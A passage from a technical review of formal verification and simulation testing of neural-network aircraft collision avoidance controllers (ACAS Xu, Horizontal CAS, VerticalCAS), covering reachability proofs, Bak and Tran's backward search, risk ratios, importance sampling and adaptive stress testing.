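A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the sets can grow. Suppose a program divides distance into cells 100 ft wide, and an intruder somewhere between 0 and 100 ft moves exactly 150 ft every second. After one second it is between 150 and 250 ft. That range touches two cells, so the program records both in full, from 100 to 300 ft. After another second the recorded range has moved to 250–450 ft, which touches three cells, so the program records 200 to 500 ft. The intruder can actually only be between 300 and 400 ft. If the danger zone began at 450 ft, the program would report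 a collision at two seconds that cannot happen then.

The networks add another source of error. If a network selects a left turn in one corner of a cell and a right turn in another, the program treats both turns as possible from every point in the cell.

### The Horizontal CAS proof

Julian and Kochenderfer used this method to prove that a complete collision avoidance system was safe, though it was simpler than the ACAS Xu prototype. Some ACAS X systems were still under development and not public, so they built an open-source imitation called Horizontal CAS. It has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. The networks have only three inputs because the speeds are fixed, at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

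They divided the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells near the ownship. The verification tool ReluVal determined which of the five advisories each of the 40 networks could issue in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, an average of about 55 microseconds per query.

The forward search started with every cell at a tau of 80 seconds and worked down to zero. At each step it also added the cells at the edge of the sensor range, because a new intruder might appear there at any time. Two aircraft can remain at the same altitude, so the search continued after tau reached zero. After another 115 seconds the reachable set stopped changing, so the proof holds for all later times. No intruder could come closer than 1,046 ft, about twice the NMAC limit.

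The program checked the distance only once per second, but at these low speeds it did not miss any NMACs between checks. The distance can change by at most 385 ft per second, so aircraft that are at least 1,046 ft apart at every whole second cannot come closer than about 850 ft in between. Clavière and colleagues rightly object to reachability methods that look only at separate instants, because at higher speeds an NMAC could begin and end between two of them.

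The proof depends much more on its other assumptions. The ownship must turn at exactly the rate the advisory specifies, and the intruder must not turn at all. When the two researchers allowed small deviations in the turn rates, an NMAC entered the reachable set. The same happened when they gave both aircraft the same speed, which they attributed to overapproximation letting the intruder get closer than it really could. They also tried position errors of up to 5%. Many of the cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the ownship in the model could reverse its turn repeatedly until an NMAC occurred. The method cannot determine whether the real networks would ever do that, so a failure to prove safety is not evidence of a real failure.

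Forward reachability can also show how late the system may begin to act, for example when another aircraft has forced the ownship towards the intruder. In Horizontal CAS, the proof still succeeded if the intruder was already close at the start, as long as it was outside a circle with a radius of 6,800 ft, centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship. With a circle of 6,000 ft, centred 4,000 ft ahead, it failed. (These sizes follow from the published formula and the ownship's speed.)

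### Forward analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype

The 45 prototype networks are harder to analyse because they are larger and cover wide ranges of speed. Clavière and colleagues applied forward reachability to a controller of this kind with both aircraft at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. Their method bounds the aircraft's motion at every instant, not only at whole seconds. It also allows for computing time by having each advisory take effect one second after the measurement it is based on. They assumed a sensor range of 8,000 ft, which leaves less than six seconds in a head-on encounter before the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other.

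In *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties*, Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used the tools NNV and nnenum to propagate star sets through selected encounters. They concluded that this kind of analysis was becoming more feasible, but Sheikhi and Bak note that the team's closed-loop work considered position uncertainty of only a few hundred feet around particular test cases. In 2023 they judged that the tools still could not complete a full check covering all speeds and headings.

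### Working backwards from the collision

Backward reachability starts from the NMAC and computes which states could have led to it one second earlier, then which states could have led to those, and so on. If the search reaches a permitted starting state, it has found a complete path to a collision. If every backward path ends before reaching one, no encounter can end in an NMAC.

Working backward has the advantage of starting from a small region. The NMAC region is a circle with a radius of 500 ft, while the starting positions surround a circle with a radius of ten nautical miles. The difficulty is that a network's output is easy to compute from its input, but it is hard to find every input that produces a given output. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward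 analysis, partly because the known techniques scale badly. It presents new algorithms that approximate the backward sets from outside and from inside, and combines them with forward analysis. An outer approximation can support a proof of safety because it includes every dangerous state, and an inner one can support a counterexample because it includes only dangerous states.

In 2022, Bak and Tran avoided the difficulty by changing the controller slightly so that its networks receive only a finite number of different inputs.

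### Rounding the inputs

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, by Jia and Rinard (2021), had used the idea for open-loop properties. They placed a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest point of a fixed grid. All inputs that round to the same point then produce the same output, so a program can check any property by running the network on each relevant grid point. The check also avoids the floating-point errors that affect tools such as Reluplex, if it runs the network exactly as the aircraft's computer will.

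Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original ACAS Xu training data, so they modified the Horizontal CAS code to produce a table with variable speeds and trained two networks. The grid for each network had 860,672 points. They tested property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was weak right.

| Method | Five layers of 50 units | Seven layers of 100 units |
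|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, without rounding | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| The 60 grid points relevant to property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took about 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one. Enumeration slowed down much less because it runs the network a fixed number of times. But it checks only 60 points, while ReluVal covers every input in the region, so enumeration is a complete proof only for a controller that rounds its inputs.

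Bak and Tran applied the same principle to whole encounters. Their method, state quantization, rounds the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, then converts the rounded values into the distances and angles that the networks take as input. With position cells of 500 ft, for example, an intruder 1,730 ft ahead is in the cell from 1,500 to 2,000 ft, so the network receives 1,750 ft, the middle of that cell. The rounding affects only what the network receives, and the aircraft still move continuously.

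### Bak and Tran's algorithm

The algorithm needs a model of the aircraft that it can run backwards exactly. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an ownship that follows each advisory instantly and precisely, and an intruder that flies straight. If the model describes an aircraft by its heading, the equations of a turn are nonlinear. If it uses the two components of the velocity instead, vx and vy, the equations become linear. A turn at u radians per second changes them within one second to

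vx′ = vx cos u − vy sin u

vy′ = vx sin u + vy cos u

and moves the aircraft to

x′ = x + (sin u / u) vx − ((1 − cos u) / u) vy

y′ = y + ((1 − cos u) / u) vx + (sin u / u) vy

Each advisory has a fixed turn rate, so the sines and cosines are constants. (For the clear-of-conflict advisory, the aircraft flies straight and the model adds the velocity to the position.) The equations have exactly one solution backward in time, so a program can compute where the aircraft was one second earlier without overapproximation.

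The search begins by dividing all the unsafe states into small parts, called partitions:

| Quantity | Range | Step | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | within 500 ft | squares of 500 ft | 4 |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship heading | 360° | 1.5° | 240 |
| Last advisory | five advisories | – | 5 |
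| Tau | always zero, or falling by one each second | – | 2 |

Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 partitions. For each of them, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It reverses the last second of flight and obtains the exact set of states from which the last advisory leads into the partition. If tau falls during the encounter, it is one second higher in these states.
2. It lists every rounded state that the set touches.
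3. It runs the networks on each rounded state, once for each of the five advisories that might have been in force before.
4. It keeps a rounded state only if the network really issues the advisory that the path requires. If the network issues any other advisory, the aircraft would have flown elsewhere, and this path could not have occurred.
5. It repeats the procedure from the states it has kept, going back another second each time. If all the rounded states passed the test, it continues with the whole set. If only some did, it cuts the set into pieces and continues with those that passed.
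6. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC. If it runs out of states first, the partition is safe.

Suppose a set touches nine rounded states and the network issues the required advisory in eight of them. The algorithm discards the ninth piece and traces the other eight further back. A forward search that works with whole cells would have kept the false path, which would have enlarged its reachable set.

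The algorithm only runs the networks on single points, so it doesn't need to analyze ReLUs. It would work equally well with larger networks or other types of unit.

A path to a collision in the rounded system may not be a failure of the original networks, because rounding may have changed an advisory during the encounter. To check, Bak and Tran take a point well inside the set of starting states the search found and simulate the encounter forwards from there, using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft still come within 500 ft of each other with tau at zero, the failure is real. Otherwise, the program halves the size of one rounding step, taking position, speed and heading in turn, and searches again.

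Bak and Tran prove that this process ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real NMAC in the original one. Suppose there is a small ball of starting states from which the original networks issue the same sequence of advisories and every encounter ends in an NMAC. Because the equations of motion are linear and reversible, they map this ball to a region of unsafe states with nonzero volume. As the grid gets finer, one partition eventually fits entirely inside that region, and the replay from it produces an NMAC. If no such ball exists, the process still ends in theory, because computers store numbers with finite precision, but it may take impractically long.

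A successful replay shows that the original networks fail, and anyone can reproduce the failure by simulating a single encounter. A proof of safety covers only the rounded system, so it would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft used the same rounding.

### Speed of the search

To compare their method with the forward proof of Horizontal CAS, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the same 200 and 185 ft/s. They used the prototype's own larger networks and 250 ft position cells. The algorithm proved all 38,400 partitions safe in 60.6 seconds.

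Bak and Tran ran their 60.6-second proof on a server with 128 virtual processors. If all of them were busy the whole time, the proof used about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of the 227 processor-hours used for the Horizontal CAS proof. Dividing 227 hours by 60.6 seconds gives a factor of more than 13,000, but that compares processor time with elapsed time. The proofs also differ in scope, because only the Horizontal CAS proof covers networks that receive unrounded inputs.

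### Failures across the full range of speeds

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe for every speed in its operating range, but the search found paths to a collision, usually in less than a minute. They replayed these encounters with the original networks and confirmed the NMACs. These occurred even though the sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed every advisory immediately and the intruder never turned. Random simulation rarely finds such encounters, especially those with a fast ownship.

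Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a fast ownship only. With position cells of 250 ft and speed steps of 50 ft/s, the rounded system was safe at all ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof covered 3.7 million partitions and took about 32 minutes. The slowest partition took 63 seconds.

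This range covers less than a fifth of the ownship speeds the designers built the system for. Few unmanned aircraft would fly this fast, since 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was still safe if the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but not if tau was falling. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a real NMAC with an ownship speed of 964.1 ft/s.

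They also tried the opposite restriction, a slow intruder and an ownship of any speed. This did not help either, since the original networks failed to avoid an intruder flying at only 390.1 ft/s.

### Four encounters and what straight flight would have done

Bak and Tran published second-by-second records of four failures. The records show what the system did, but not whether the aircraft came closer together than they would have if the ownship had ignored the system and kept flying straight.

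The published starting states are precise enough to calculate this. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 ft/s and the intruder, 61,462 ft away, at 1,100 ft/s. With the ownship at the origin and flying along the x-axis, the intruder starts at x = −59,367 ft and y = 15,910 ft, behind the ownship and to its left. Relative to the ownship, it moves 937.7 ft forwards and 322.4 ft to the right every second. The formula for the time to closest approach gives

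t = (59,367 × 937.7 + 15,910 × 322.4) / (937.7² + 322.4²) ≈ 61.8 s

At that moment the intruder would be about 1,380 ft behind the ownship and 4,030 ft to its right, a distance of about 4,260 ft. With the system in control, the distance fell to 253.5 ft.

The last column of the following table gives the results of the same calculation for all four encounters. The distances with the system are the lowest recorded while tau is zero. The records have only one entry per second, so the aircraft may have come slightly closer between entries.

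| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance with the system | Distance in straight flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate right turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309.3 ft | 493 ft |
| Turn back into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 253.5 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Right turn held too long | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | 56,000 ft |
| Reversal from left to right | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 470.9 ft | 75 ft |

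In the encounter with the long right turn, the aircraft start at different altitudes, so its last figure is the distance when tau reaches zero. In the other three encounters, the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout.

### Conflicts that the system failed to prevent

In two of the encounters, the aircraft are already on course for an NMAC. One of these is the immediate right turn, in which the intruder approaches from ahead and to the left at eight times the ownship's speed. As soon as the distance drops below 60,760 ft, the system orders a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right, sometimes more sharply, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 ft apart.

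Bak and Tran attribute the NMAC to the intruder coming into range too late for such a slow ownship, and they suggest that a longer range might solve the problem. But the ownship still had enough time to avoid the NMAC when the intruder came into range. If it had begun a weak left turn in that same second and held it, the closest approach would have been about 2,700 ft, according to the same equations of motion. The direction of the turn therefore contributed at least as much to the NMAC as its timing. If the ownship had flown straight, the intruder would have come only 7 ft inside the 500 ft limit, and the right turn brought it closer.

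In the other encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead and to the right, on a course that would take it within 75 ft of the ownship after 131 seconds. The system does not react for 55 seconds. It then orders a weak left turn and maintains it for 86 seconds, until the intruder is almost directly behind and flying in nearly the same direction. The aircraft are 4,852 ft apart when the system switches to a strong right turn. Sixteen seconds later, they are 470.9 ft apart.

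The switch coincides with a jump in one of the inputs. The networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and both ends of this range mean "directly behind". In the second before the switch, the angle was −179.29 degrees. Then the intruder crossed the line behind the ownship and the angle became 179.39 degrees. The true direction changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the input moved from one end of its range to the other. A network's structure does not force it to give similar outputs at the two ends.

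Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A further calculation supports them. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the intruder would have passed about 700 ft away, so the reversal caused the NMAC. But the jump does not always have this effect. In two of the other encounters, the direction crosses the same line during a weak right turn, and the ownship keeps turning right. A few tests of the crossing could therefore easily miss the fault.

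### Conflicts that the system caused

Without the system, the remaining two encounters would not have led to an NMAC. In the worked example, the intruder is behind the slow ownship. On a straight course, it would have crossed the ownship's track about 13,000 ft behind it and then overtaken it at a safe distance on the right. The system gives clear of conflict for seven seconds, then orders a weak right turn, towards the side where the intruder will pass, and keeps the ownship turning right until the end. By then the ownship is about 3,700 ft to the right of its original track, and the intruder is 253.5 ft away.

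Network N₁,₁ orders the first of these turns. Katz and colleagues had proved that it satisfies property 6, which requires a "clear of conflict" advisory for certain distant intruders. The intruder here is about nine nautical miles away and almost directly behind, but the proof still holds because property 6 applies only if the intruder's heading is within about 0.3 degrees of opposite to the ownship's. In this encounter the headings differ by only 17 degrees.

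In the encounter with the long right turn, both aircraft are fast, and they have 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation. On straight courses they would pass about 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, still at different altitudes. The system advises clear of conflict for five seconds. It orders a weak right turn in the same second that the falling tau switches it from the network for a tau of 80 seconds to the one for 60. It keeps the ownship turning right for 70 seconds, the last seven at the strong rate.

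This turns the ownship through 115 degrees, onto nearly the same course as the intruder, which is 234 ft/s faster and catches up from behind. When tau reaches zero, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit for an NMAC, but without the turn they would have been more than nine nautical miles apart. Bak and Tran suggest that the ownship could have avoided the NMAC by ending the right turn in the final few seconds. The equations of motion support this, giving a distance of about 830 ft if the ownship had flown straight for the last seven seconds.

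Bak and Tran warn that the risk ratio can hide conflicts of this kind, because a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few new ones.

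## Why simulation and testing miss these cases

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute, even though engineers had already simulated networks of the same kind in millions of encounters and found them about as safe as the table. Both results can be true because the simulations estimated how often near mid-air collisions happen in a varied mix of encounters, while Bak and Tran searched backward for any starting state that leads to one, however rare.

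### Encounter models

Engineers test collision avoidance systems mostly in simulation, because flight tests can cover very few situations. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X designed to replace TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that the team behind it flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft had to stay safely apart throughout, and the team used the data partly to check its simulations.

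The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a probability distribution that describes how two aircraft move in roughly the last minute before they pass each other. The standard American model uses nine months of radar recordings from 2007 and 2008. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports that these recordings contain over 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters, or one encounter for every 61 flight hours.

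The model consists of two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another and are unrelated to neural networks. One generates the starting state and preserves the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at high altitude to fly faster. The other uses the current state to generate the changes in each time step. Together they can produce any number of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones. Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter, but in this one an aircraft can change its turn rate or vertical rate at any moment.

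A system's score in simulation depends partly on the traffic model. Espindle and colleagues found that 60–75% of the aircraft in American encounters fly level, compared with 35–55% in Europe. TCAS performs worse with climbing or descending aircraft, so it scores better with the American model. For new types of aircraft, there may be too few recordings to build a model, and Katz and colleagues note that engineers then have to rely on expert judgement.

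### What the risk ratio adds together

In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw many random encounters from the model, run each one with and without the system, and count the NMACs. Espindle and colleagues ran 500,000 encounters. Without TCAS, the probability of an NMAC was 0.0030 per encounter. TCAS version 7.0 reduced it to 12.45% of that value if only one aircraft carried the system, and to 1.61% if both carried it and both pilots followed the advisories. These percentages, called risk ratios, correspond to the reductions by factors of 8 and 62 in the review by Katz and colleagues.

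Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith (2009), in *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis*, sort NMACs into three groups. A resolved NMAC happens only without the system, an unresolved one happens with or without it, and an induced one happens only with it. In these terms,

risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / (unresolved + resolved)

Because the formula adds unresolved and induced NMACs together, two very different systems can have the same score. Here is an invented example:

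| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Resolved | 900 | 950 |
| Unresolved | 100 | 50 |
| Induced | 0 | 50 |
| Risk ratio | 10% | 10% |

System B prevents more near mid-air collisions than system A, but it also brings together 50 pairs of aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Two of Bak and Tran's four published encounters are of this kind.

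Simulation can reveal induced NMACs if analysts count them separately, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory has done for decades. In an evaluation of TCAS version 6.04A, Chludzinski (1999) compared each encounter with the "planned encounter", the same flight without TCAS. The laboratory found 639 simulated encounters that ended in an NMAC although both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots responded properly, and sorted them into 30 categories.

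Billingsley and colleagues added a third aircraft to the usual two and found about five times as many induced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and more than twice as many unresolved ones. They had expected an increase because the aircraft with TCAS now had two others to avoid. TCAS still prevented most NMACs, with a risk ratio of 13.33%, but that ratio alone would not have shown the fivefold rise in induced NMACs.

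For the compressed networks, Julian and colleagues published the overall probabilities of an NMAC, an alert, a reversal and a split advisory (an alert that stops and starts again). They did not separate induced from unresolved NMACs.

### Noise and blame

Julian and colleagues first simulated the single large network in 1.5 million encounters. The probability of an NMAC was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. In the later test of 10 million encounters, the final array of small networks had about one NMAC per 6,900 encounters, slightly fewer than the revised table.

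If every encounter counted equally, the array had 1,451 NMACs and the table had 1,472. That difference of 21 could easily be chance, since two independent sets of runs would typically differ by about 54. The array and the table could also have similar totals but fail in different encounters. The first version of the array had about 1,846 NMACs in the same set of encounters, so the networks must have failed in at least 374 where the table did not. By contrast, in the two encounters that Julian and colleagues illustrate, a network avoids an NMAC where the table fails.

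The simulations included sensor noise, as a realistic test should, but the noise makes it hard to tell why a particular NMAC happened. The network may have received a wrong position, the intruder may have turned at a bad moment, or the network may have chosen a bad advisory from correct data. Bak and Tran point out that the overall probability does not show which of these was the cause. An engineer could replay each failure without the noise, but even if the NMAC disappears, the network may have responded badly to an error it should have tolerated.

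### 300 million simulated encounters

Bak and Tran removed these uncertainties from their own simulations by making the same ideal assumptions as in their proofs. They started each encounter with the aircraft between 60,760 and 63,160 ft apart and drew the speeds, headings and directions uniformly from the system's whole operating range, rather than using an encounter model.

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with tau falling from a random starting value between 25 and 160 seconds. The equal-altitude batches contained 17.07 NMACs on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The batches with tau falling contained 0.07 on average, or seven in all 150 million encounters. When tau falls, an NMAC occurs only if the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other just as tau reaches zero, so fewer random starting values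 lead to one.

The failures in simulation also covered a narrower range of speeds than those from the backward search:

| | Simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, tau falling | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an NMAC, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |

Bak and Tran report that in the simulated failures at equal altitude, the intruder's average speed was 997.8 ft/s and the ownship's was 133.4 ft/s. This contradicts their statement that most of these failures had a slow intruder and a fast ownship.

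The figures for the intruder's speed contain another inconsistency. Bak and Tran give a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s, but speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with a mean of 997.8 ft/s can't have a standard deviation above about 119 ft/s, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the mean and standard deviation are correct, the slowest intruder flew at no more than about 890 ft/s, which is still more than twice the speed of the intruder in the backward search.

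The comparison slightly favours the backward search, because Bak and Tran directed it at particular speeds, such as the 50 ft/s-wide range that contained the failure at 964.1 ft/s. A tester could also limit the simulations to that range, which would then receive 22 times as many encounters.

The networks would have had an excellent risk ratio in these simulations, despite all the failures that the backward search found. The direction to the intruder is random, so the fraction of encounters that would lead to an NMAC in straight flight is arcsin(500/ρ)/π, where ρ is the starting distance. This is about 0.26%, or 3,850 encounters in a batch of 1.5 million. With 17 NMACs per batch at equal altitude, the risk ratio is about 0.4%, which is lower than any of the TCAS scores above. The comparison is unfair to TCAS, though, because its simulated encounters were far more varied.

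### How many runs are enough

If the probability of a failure in one encounter is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. Bak and Tran's averages lead to the following numbers:

| | Same altitude | Tau falling |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Encounters for a 95% chance of one failure | 263,000 | 64 million |
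| Chance of at least one failure in 1.5 million | over 99.99% | 7% |

The figure of 64 million is uncertain because it is based on only seven failures, which are statistically consistent with anything from about 30 million to 160 million.

Simulations of this size are feasible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce a comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS whose largest set had 75 million encounters. Testing could therefore reveal that the prototype networks fail, and would do so quickly for aircraft at the same altitude.

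However, finding one kind of failure does not reveal the others. A fault that affects only a fast ownship may be far rarer than the average failure, so engineers may repair the common kind and believe they have solved the problem. By the same formula, if 150 million encounters contain no failure of a certain kind, its probability is below about one in 50 million, with 95% confidence. The probability may still not be zero, just as the small example network had a spike that evenly spaced tests missed.

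The backward search can reach a tiny set of dangerous starting states as easily as a large one if the grid is fine enough.

### Collision rates in the 2023 benchmark

Sheikhi and Bak later published simulated collision rates for a series of benchmark problems, using one million encounters for each. The column headings give the rates in percent, but the captions describe them as collisions per million simulations. When all the variables are random and the aircraft are at the same altitude, the rate is 0.0008. This cannot mean collisions per million, since one million encounters cannot contain a fraction of a collision. Read as a percentage, it means eight collisions, or 12 per 1.5 million. Bak and Tran's average of 17.07 is close enough for chance to explain the difference.

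(One rate in the second table, 0.00009, makes sense in neither unit. As a percentage of one million encounters, it would be 0.9 of a collision.)

Some of the benchmarks hold certain variables at fixed values, which changes the rate enormously:

| Random variables | Fixed speeds (ownship, intruder) | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 8 |
| Intruder's position and heading | 133 and 1,194 ft/s | 687 |
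| Intruder's heading only | 109 and 695 ft/s | 2,258 |

The last row includes an intruder much slower than any that Bak and Tran reported from their uniform simulations. Simulation can therefore find such cases easily when somebody has chosen suitable starting values, but it is hard to know which values to choose.

Sheikhi and Bak also let the intruder turn at a constant rate. With all other variables random, the number of collisions per million rose from 8 to between 411 and 599, depending on the direction and sharpness of the turn. These extra collisions are weaker evidence against the networks because, as Sheikhi and Bak observe, no advisory can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that keeps turning towards it. In a simulation with realistic manoeuvres, collisions caused mainly by the intruder's behaviour could easily outnumber those caused by the networks alone.

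### Importance sampling

Testers do not have to sample blindly. In importance sampling, they draw dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would and then correct for this by giving each one less weight. If the model generates an encounter x with probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), the estimate from N encounters is

P(NMAC) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x) / q(x)

where the sum runs over the encounters that ended in an NMAC. An encounter that the tester draws 100 times too often counts as one hundredth of an NMAC, so the estimate is correct on average.

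Espindle and colleagues used this method to compare TCAS versions 7.0 and 7.1, and found risk ratios of 1.61% and 1.59% when both aircraft were equipped. In 500,000 encounters drawn directly from the model, each version would have had about 24 near mid-air collisions, with an expected difference of 0.3. That sample would have been far too small to detect the improvement.

Choosing q is difficult, and Katz and colleagues mention the cross-entropy method, which adjusts q over several rounds. A poor choice can hide failures. Suppose a tester notices that the prototype networks fail with slow ownships and fast intruders, and so samples only ownship speeds below 200 ft/s and intruder speeds above 900 ft/s. This region is one forty-fourth of the full range of speeds, so the tester sees up to 44 times as many failures of the familiar kind. But the failure with an ownship at 964.1 ft/s can no longer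 appear. A careful tester would give every encounter some chance of being drawn, but encounters outside the region would still get few runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches simulations for likely failures of a collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learning program, which improves its choices by trial and error, chooses the events that would otherwise be random and tries to make the system fail. It receives a large reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely path to an NMAC earns the highest total.

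The program controls only the seed of the simulator's random number generator, which determines all the random events. It needs no access to the system's internals, so Lee and colleagues could test prototypes of ACAS Xa that they had received as compiled software. The method can also include sensor errors or wind, which makes it more flexible than Bak and Tran's search. In these experiments, though, the sensors were perfect, the pilots responded after fixed delays, and only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random.

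The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 starting situations. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first advisory. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. In another, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast.

The likelihoods help engineers decide which failures to examine first, and a counterexample from verification normally has no likelihood attached. But the likelihoods are only as accurate as the encounter model. Lee and colleagues call the combination of the sharp turn and the fast descent operationally very unlikely, although the model gives that encounter a probability density 12 times that of the altitude crossing.

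A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. It could also compare a neural network with the table it replaces, to look directly for NMACs that compression causes. It could look for induced NMACs if the second simulation used an aircraft with no collision avoidance system.

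In the other 82 starting situations, the search found no path that ended in an NMAC, so it returned the most dangerous path it had found. Lee and colleagues point out that these results are inconclusive, because either no NMAC was possible from a given start or the search missed one.

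## Failures found in other neural controllers

The failures described so far all come from one set of networks, so they could be specific to that set. Researchers have since applied formal verification to controllers for vertical collision avoidance, cars, airships, small robots and taxiing aircraft, and in most cases they found failures.

If a network compresses an existing policy, engineers can judge it by examining where the two disagree. A network trained directly, for example with rewards for reaching a goal, has no such reference, so engineers need another standard of correct behaviour.

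### A proved rule as the standard

One such standard is a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state and leaves the choice between them open. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from an envelope already proved safe, meaning that any controller that always obeys it avoids collisions forever (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*). They then need to check only that the network obeys the envelope in every state from which a collision is still avoidable. This is an open-loop property, but proving it also proves that the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

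Their simplest example is a car following another car. Let p be the gap between them and v its rate of change, which is negative when the gap is closing. The brakes can change v by 100 units per second. A crash is still avoidable as long as

200p ≥ v²

The network makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds, so the envelope permits coasting only if the car could still stop in time after another 0.1 seconds:

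200(p + 0.1v) > v²

At p = 5 and v = −25, the first condition holds because 1,000 is more than 625, but the second fails because its left side is only 500. If the car coasts for a tenth of a second from this state, a crash becomes unavoidable.

The team used reinforcement learning, with no earlier policy to copy, to train a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs to drive this car. The check took 87 seconds and found unsafe commands for about 3% of the inputs. The team then followed the car from one of the faulty regions to an actual crash, caused by a wrong decision at roughly p = 5 and v = −25.

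They also trained a network directly to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew a test of 30,000 steps without a crash. Verification nevertheless found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, and confirmed counterexamples in 72 regions. ("Potentially" because the exact check of each region had a limit of four seconds.)

The crashes require particular sequences of gusts, but the training and the test both used uniformly random gusts, which tend to cancel out. If each gust were equally likely to push the airship towards an obstacle or away from it, the chance of 20 in a row pushing towards it would be about one in a million.

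### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues' largest test is of the VerticalCAS networks, the ones most similar to those in ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS is an open-source system by Julian and Kochenderfer. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes it as loosely modelled on the ACAS X logic for climbs and descents. Its networks compress a table, and each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and selects one of nine advisories. As in ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which network runs.

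The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against it for all encounters in which the intruder flies level, the aircraft are within 8,000 ft of each other vertically, and 6 to 40 seconds remain before a possible NMAC. They left out the clear-of-conflict advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Faulty regions | Time to first counterexample |
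|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min |

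The climb and descent rates are minimums. The network is a single linear function within each faulty region. The regions can differ greatly in size, so their number doesn't measure how much of the input space is faulty.

The envelope's conditions contain squares and products, which most verification tools cannot handle. The team's tool encloses these terms between straight lines and uses nnenum to search the resulting linear problem. It then checks every counterexample against the exact formula. All the apparent counterexamples for the "do not climb" network came from the approximation, so the network would have looked unsafe without this check.

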